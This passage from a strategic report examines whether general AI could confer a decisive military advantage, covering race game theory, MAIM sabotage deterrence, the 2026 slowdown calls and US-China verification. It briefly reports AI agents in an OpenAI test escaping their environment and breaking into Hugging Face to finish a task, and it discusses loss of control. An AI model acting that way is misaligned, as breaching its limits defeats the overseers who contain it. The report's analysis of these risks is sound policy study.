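This combination is the best case for a decisive advantage because neither part has to be perfect. It still leaves an 8% chance of losing at least one city, and it depends on generous assumptions. If each warhead travels with ten convincing decoys, the defender needs 44 interceptors per warhead instead of four. Aschenbrenner argues that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But firing more interceptors doesn't help if they all share a flaw.

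A rival can also avoid the defence. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, weapons that approach from orbit, and underwater drones that civilian ships could release near a port. Since nobody can build thousands of interceptors in secret, the rival would have years to prepare one of these weapons.

### Mass-produced drones

Aschenbrenner imagines factories full of robots producing billions of drones. Mitre makes the more modest claim that general AI could change the balance between precision (a few accurate weapons) and mass (many cheap ones). Small drones used to be inaccurate or needed a pilot each. If software can guide them all, an army may be able to have both precision and mass.

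In recent wars, drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russia's advance. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked bombers parked at airfields, including some that can carry nuclear weapons. That attack comes closest to the swarm of saboteurs Aschenbrenner describes. It destroyed or damaged some aircraft but left Russia with most of its nuclear forces, including all of its missile submarines.

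Fearon expects drones to help defenders more than attackers, because advancing troops must cross open ground where drones can see them. If he is right, general AI would make territory harder to conquer once both sides had the technology.

The state with the best AI might not have the most drones. Chinese factories make most of the world's small commercial drones, and a state with slightly worse AI could win if it had ten times as many aircraft. The advantage would then go to the state with the better industry, unless general AI helped the state that led in AI to build factories much faster.

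### Why military power may change slowly

Amadori and colleagues call the belief in a decisive lead the "dominance doctrine". They contrast it with the "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without letting one state prevail over all the others. These supporters often point out that before an invention can strengthen an army, companies have to build factories, soldiers have to train, and generals have to agree to give up old weapons and habits.

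Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. He compared the forces to someone who sits down to a feast with his "jaw wired shut".

The tank took more than twenty years to reach its full effect. Britain first used tanks in 1916, when they were slow and often broke down. By 1940 France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, and some French tanks had better guns and armour. Germany won partly because it had organised its tanks better, putting radios in them and grouping them in divisions that worked closely with aircraft.

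Electricity spread through factories at a similar pace. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power in American factories. Many owners had replaced one big steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories. Pruet and colleagues think people may be using AI in the same unimaginative way today.

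The Gulf War also fits this pattern. Engineers had begun work in the 1960s and 1970s on the stealth aircraft and guided weapons used in 1991, and American forces had spent much of the 1980s learning to use them together.

Some military changes happen quickly. Britain went from its first radar experiment in 1935 to a working chain of stations in time for the Battle of Britain in 1940. The Manhattan Project took about three years, and Ukraine rebuilt much of its army around drones in about two. In each case, a war or the fear of one pushed people to change. A state that believed general AI would give a decisive advantage would presumably hurry too, and so would its rivals.

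Unlike tanks or motors, general AI might also do some of the work of adapting to it. It could design the factory, write the training course and plan the exercises. Fearon doubts that this would be enough, because many delays come from conflicts between people. An AI can propose closing an air base to pay for drones, but the air force and the local members of Congress will still object. A dictatorship might overrule such objections faster, but it would also risk rushing into a large mistake.

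The view that AI will change armies slowly is most convincing for weapons that need new factories and new kinds of military unit, and weakest for software that improves equipment already in service. The Pentagon was using commercial language models in Maven within about two years of ChatGPT's release, so parts of an army can change quickly even if the whole does not.

### A decisive advantage or a large one

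*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance can subdue its opponents in many situations but still has to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a strategic monopoly no longer has to fear them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses an even stronger idea, a "decisive strategic advantage" that covers every kind of power and lasts indefinitely. It concludes that reducing the harm from retaliation to a tolerable level would take "a battery of demanding technical conditions".

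| Use of AI | Large but ordinary advantage | Decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Blinds enemy forces in the first days of a war | Blocks every nuclear launch order until other weapons destroy the missiles |
| Submarine detection | Makes some patrols unsafe and forces the rival to pay for alternatives | Lets the attacker destroy every submarine at the same moment |
| Missile defence | Protects bases and cities from small attacks | Stops all surviving warheads, however they arrive |
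| Drones | Help to take or hold territory | Disable all nuclear forces, including those at sea |

On the available evidence, general AI could plausibly give a state a large but ordinary military advantage. AI already helps targeting staffs work faster and finds flaws in software, and it is improving at both. A state with general AI could probably plan faster, repair its networks sooner and get more from the same number of aircraft than a rival without it. This could decide a war over a limited objective. Fearon gives the example of Taiwan, where China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion.

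To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would need to be years ahead, or a few months ahead while AI improved extraordinarily fast. It would also need breakthroughs against several kinds of nuclear force at once, and enough confidence to act on an untested plan. None of this contradicts known physics, and a superintelligence might find a route that nobody has thought of. But the public case for a decisive advantage relies on extrapolation and imagined weapons, while sceptics can point to nuclear forces that already exist and that their owners can change.

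Whether the advantage is decisive also depends on the rival. A state without nuclear weapons could be as helpless against an army with general AI as Iraq was in 1991, unless it had a nuclear-armed ally. A state with a few dozen warheads and poor radar would have reason to worry about improvements that Russia or the United States could withstand. The owner of general AI might therefore be able to defeat many states long before it could defeat a major nuclear power.

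## Whether racing to general AI makes a state safer

Racing to general AI could make a state safer if a rival would otherwise build it first and use it to threaten the state. It could also make the state less safe by provoking an attack, or by leaving too little time to learn how to control the technology. Which effect is larger depends a lot on how the rival responds to the race.

### The case for racing

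Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, said in September 2026 that winning the AI race and staying ahead was probably one of the most important things the United States had to do, for its economy as well as its armed forces. He called it a race the country cannot lose, according to Népszava, a Hungarian newspaper that quoted him from Politico. The heads of several AI companies had just called for a slowdown. MeriTalk reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected the idea on 23 September as "unilateral disarmament".

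Both men assume that China will keep going whatever the United States does. If so, an American slowdown would only change who builds general AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to make its AI safe, while a country level with its rival does not have the time. This is probably the best argument for racing, because it answers the objection that racing is reckless.

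Officials don't always mean general AI when they talk about the race. ExecutiveGov reports that in a speech the same week, Meink described plans for at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft and 500 cheaper uncrewed aircraft by 2032. Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that take on missions now flown by manned fighters. A state can compete to build such aircraft without trying to build general AI. Katzke and Futerman similarly distinguish keeping a general lead in technology from racing to superintelligence, and they object only to the latter.

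### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Two captured criminals each have to decide whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply the idea to AI. In this illustration, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one:

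| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes to supporters of racing the view that the United States and China should each race, whatever the other does. On this view, if China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The paper notes that only the ranking of these payoffs matters, not their exact size.

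Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. These are their payoffs:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If one state races, the other still does better by racing too. But if China holds back, the United States now gets a payoff of 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. Neither state gains by abandoning mutual restraint alone, so it is stable. A mutual race is also stable, so two states that would both prefer restraint can end up racing because they don't trust each other.

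Whether the race is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether a state prefers racing alone to mutual restraint. Suppose the United States values a safe victory at 100, mutual restraint at 90 and a catastrophe at 0. If racing alone brings a catastrophe with probability *d* and a safe victory otherwise, its expected value is 100(1 − *d*), which is less than 90 once *d* is above 10%. If the United States valued restraint at only 50, it would accept a risk of up to 50%. With the same estimate of the danger, a state that mainly wants to survive could therefore be in a trust dilemma, while a state that wants to dominate could be in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive.

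Even in a trust dilemma, a state needs some confidence in its rival. If *q* is the chance that China holds back, then with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs the United States should hold back when:

10*q* > 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*)

This is true whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. They conclude that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect. But the low figure depends on their payoffs. If holding back alone were worth −50 instead of 0, because the United States would be at China's mercy, the United States would need to be about 86% confident that China would hold back too. Someone who fears Chinese domination that much could accept the trust dilemma and still insist on strict checks.

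Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational despite the danger. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States should therefore build, unless an agreement could cut the chance of China building one to below 10%.

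*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, when coming second is costly and a disaster would hit everyone, the players race no matter how large the disaster would be. For example, if China were going to switch on its system regardless, with the same chance of disaster as an American one, American restraint would do nothing to prevent the disaster, so the size of the disaster would not affect the American decision.

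Other researchers see more room for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, to its game models and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Much of this disagreement is about whether one state's restraint affects what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, in which case a state that races partly creates the threat it fears.

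### A model of cutting corners

In the tables each state makes one choice, but a state that races also has to decide how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of that decision:

1. Each team draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and some maximum.
2. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
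3. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

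Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. Team A has 0.9, team B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.6. If A chose complete safety, B could win by setting its own safety just below 0.7. That would be worth almost 0.7 to B, while letting A win would be worth only 0.4. To stop B from doing this, A has to give up some safety itself. When A's safety is *s*, B can win only with a safety below *s* − 0.3, so winning is worth about *s* − 0.3 to B and letting A win is worth 0.4*s*. B has no reason to undercut A once these are equal:

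*s* − 0.3 = 0.4*s*, so *s* = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

A wins, but with a 50% chance of disaster. With two teams and public information, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead in capability | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.30 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0% |

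The model partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a team with a larger lead can be more careful. But halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, without anyone having to go faster. The model also can't show that racing would widen a lead, because it assigns teams their capabilities at random.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In their model, two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2 face an average chance of disaster of zero if neither knows any capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know everything. A team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Published estimates of the American lead could encourage this, although Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes agreements harder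 to reach.

More competitors usually increase the risk of disaster too. With public information, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. The United States and China each have several leading developers, so a race between them would involve more than two teams.

None of these percentages is a forecast. The model has one race with one winner, and it leaves out spying, sabotage, war and treaties. It assumes that all teams are equally hostile to each other and that precautions only slow a team down, whereas some real safety work makes a product more useful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model hurts every competitor equally. A real accident might hurt the careless developer most, which would give it more reason for caution. *To regulate or not* (2019) models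 a race with many rounds, so it can distinguish a race that ends soon from one that lasts for years. In that model, careless developers move faster but bear the risk themselves.

The Pentagon has already shown some willingness to trade caution for speed. In a January 2026 speech, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would treat barriers to AI as "operational risks" in areas including testing and evaluation. According to the War Department, he also set up a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Some of those requirements may be pointless paperwork, but an army learns how often a system fails by testing it.

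### Why the reasons for racing also make it dangerous

Two beliefs behind the race are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing would be extremely dangerous.

One danger is war. If China expected an American project to leave it defenceless, it would have a reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this, and none of them helps much:

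- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against.
- The United States might hide its progress, which is unlikely to work for a project that needs enormous data centres.
- China might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Better security would not solve the problem. China would keep up if its spies could steal the project's results, but it would have more reason to attack if they couldn't.

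The United States could also lose control of the system it built, which would put the country in mortal danger if the system could defeat every army. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, and that would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

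This argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to be decisive, but less well against officials who only want a large, ordinary military advantage. China would have less reason to start a war over such an advantage, and a loss of control would be less likely to be fatal. But the United States would also have less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to hurry.

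Rendall and colleagues argue against a race by citing three risks: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack, because many leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. But the same disbelief could lead leaders to ignore the danger of losing control.

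They see other ways a race could lead to war. Outsiders can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so each side might think it was stronger. AI could speed up a crisis until governments felt pressure to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. And a race would make Taiwan's chip factories more important, raising the stakes in a dispute over the island that could already lead to war.

On loss of control, a 2023 survey found that 40% of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. More concrete evidence came in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, to complete their task. The incident shows that a leading developer could not reliably keep its agents within their limits, though it does not show that the agents were seeking power.

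Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also observe that the United States has not consistently acted like a state in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China. If they are right, an American race to superintelligence could prompt China to start racing too, though American restraint would be riskier than they suggest if China has a secret programme.

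They recommend sharing research on AI safety, even without a treaty. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so sharing makes sense in both games. However, the United States might reasonably withhold research that also makes a rival's AI more useful.

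Essays by Kreps and colleagues for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania discuss whether the greatest risk is the race itself or the uncertain period before general AI arrives. If the uncertain period is worse, getting through it quickly could make the world more stable, but that benefit would have to outweigh the loss of time for developing controls.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on threats more than trust. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world with AI would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the AI. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would not attempt it. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI powers.

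They reject a Manhattan Project because China would not wait for it to succeed. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the very abilities it would ban and nobody could verify that the others had stopped. Their ladder of possible responses has five steps:

1. Spy on a project's staff and communications.
2. Secretly degrade its training, for example by making its chips fail more often.
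3. Openly attack its data centres or their power plants with software.
4. Attack the same targets physically.
5. Threaten other assets or widen the conflict.

A saboteur has to know which project to attack. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most companies is easy, because an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough. Spying on a well-guarded state project would be harder. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections.

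Another weakness of secret sabotage is that it won't deter a developer who doesn't know it happened. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without attacks, which makes sabotage easier to hide. The attack may delay the project, but a developer who blames a bug will fix it and carry on.

States would also need to agree on when a project becomes threatening. A missile launch is a distinct event, while AI takes over AI research gradually. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads rose sharply during 2026, but there was no obvious moment for China to act. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, and want rivals to make clear in advance how they would escalate. That is sensible, but it would probably require the kind of negotiation that they say MAIM can work without.

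The risk of escalation is more serious. An attack on an American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power, even if nobody died. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities and developing better cyberweapons so that states do not need to use missiles. These measures would save lives if an attack came, but they could also make one more tempting. Katzke and Futerman warn that a state may be more willing to strike if it expects to avoid full-scale retaliation.

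If a developer could spread its training over twenty sites and keep copies of the model in several places, destroying one site would achieve little. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly address a different defence, putting everything in one bunker. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could cost up to several hundred billion dollars in total, and they say rivals could sabotage it during construction. If AI comes to need less centralised computing, they suggest having AI systems inspect sites and report only whether each one is following the rules. Nobody has yet shown that two hostile states would trust such an inspector.

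Sabotaging an AI project has been compared to the Stuxnet attack, which did not end Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage might likewise delay an AI project by only a few months or years. That could be valuable if states used the time to agree on limits, but the prospect of a delay is a much weaker deterrent than the lasting fear of nuclear retaliation.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter an enemy's AI and keep its options open. This alternative to winning or slowing the race does not depend on China's cooperation or on successful sabotage, but it offers less protection against an AI that escapes human control.

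### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in an essay that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. Népszava also reports that a former Anthropic employee estimated a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years.

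These executives know the technology well and compete for the same customers, so their agreement is worth taking seriously, but it is weaker evidence that they will slow down. Katzke and Futerman describe a public promise as a fairly weak commitment, because a company that breaks it loses only some credibility. A slowdown could also suit the companies that are already ahead. And each company would have to trust the others, including any that had refused to join, which is much the same problem that states face.

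President Trump rejected the calls. He argued that China would benefit from American restrictions and described opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy", MeriTalk reports. He also maintained that people would keep control of advanced AI. *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry* (Graham, 2026) reports that he suggested an "AI Force" later that month and promised that "we will cherish it, help it, and watch over it, as it grows", but said the government would also look for "BAD". He seems to accept some supervision as long as it doesn't slow development.

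Some members of Congress wanted more. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until safeguards were in place, and he urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate an international pause. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for immediate legislation on AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal said the Pentagon was as exposed to an escaped AI as any other organisation, and complained that it had shirked its responsibility to assess that risk.

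### What the United States and China could verify

Xi arrived in the United States during this argument. After he met Trump, Axios reported on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange no later than November.

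The incident channel could be useful even if neither side trusts the other. If a Chinese data centre failed mysteriously, Beijing could ask whether the cause was an American attack or a runaway program. Washington might lie, but it would at least have a quick way to deny an attack it had not made. The channel does not limit what either country can build. A limit would require each side to check the other's promises:

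| Promise | What the other side could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Build no data centre above an agreed size | Satellite images, power supplies and chip shipments | What existing data centres are doing |
| Train no model with more than an agreed amount of computing | Cameras, records from the chips and inspections | Training spread over many sites, or more efficient methods |
| Do not let AI run AI research alone | Reports from whistleblowers and outside auditors | Most work on a closed internal network |
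| Keep people in charge of nuclear launches | Very little | The software in command centres |

Inspections create a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call the transparency-security tradeoff. A state has to reveal enough to prove it is keeping its promise, but doing so may also show inspectors how to attack it. Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes a treaty on all military AI unlikely. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because they expect superintelligence projects to look different from civilian AI.

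The companies closest to general AI are currently training models for civilian customers, so an inspector could not tell from the computers alone whether a training run was meant to produce a better office assistant or to move towards superintelligence. An agreement between states to restrain the race would therefore have to limit something measurable, such as the computing used in training, whatever its purpose. Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make such limits harder to enforce. A treaty based on computing might work for some years and then need replacing.

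Suppose the American lead is about six months, and the United States stops while China secretly continues. China would need roughly six months to catch up, so the United States could respond in time if it discovered the breach within three. The leader can therefore try restraint without perfect verification. But if AI doubled the speed of Chinese research, China would catch up in three months, and discovering the breach after that would be too late. A freeze would also keep China behind, so China would probably want something in return, such as access to better chips.
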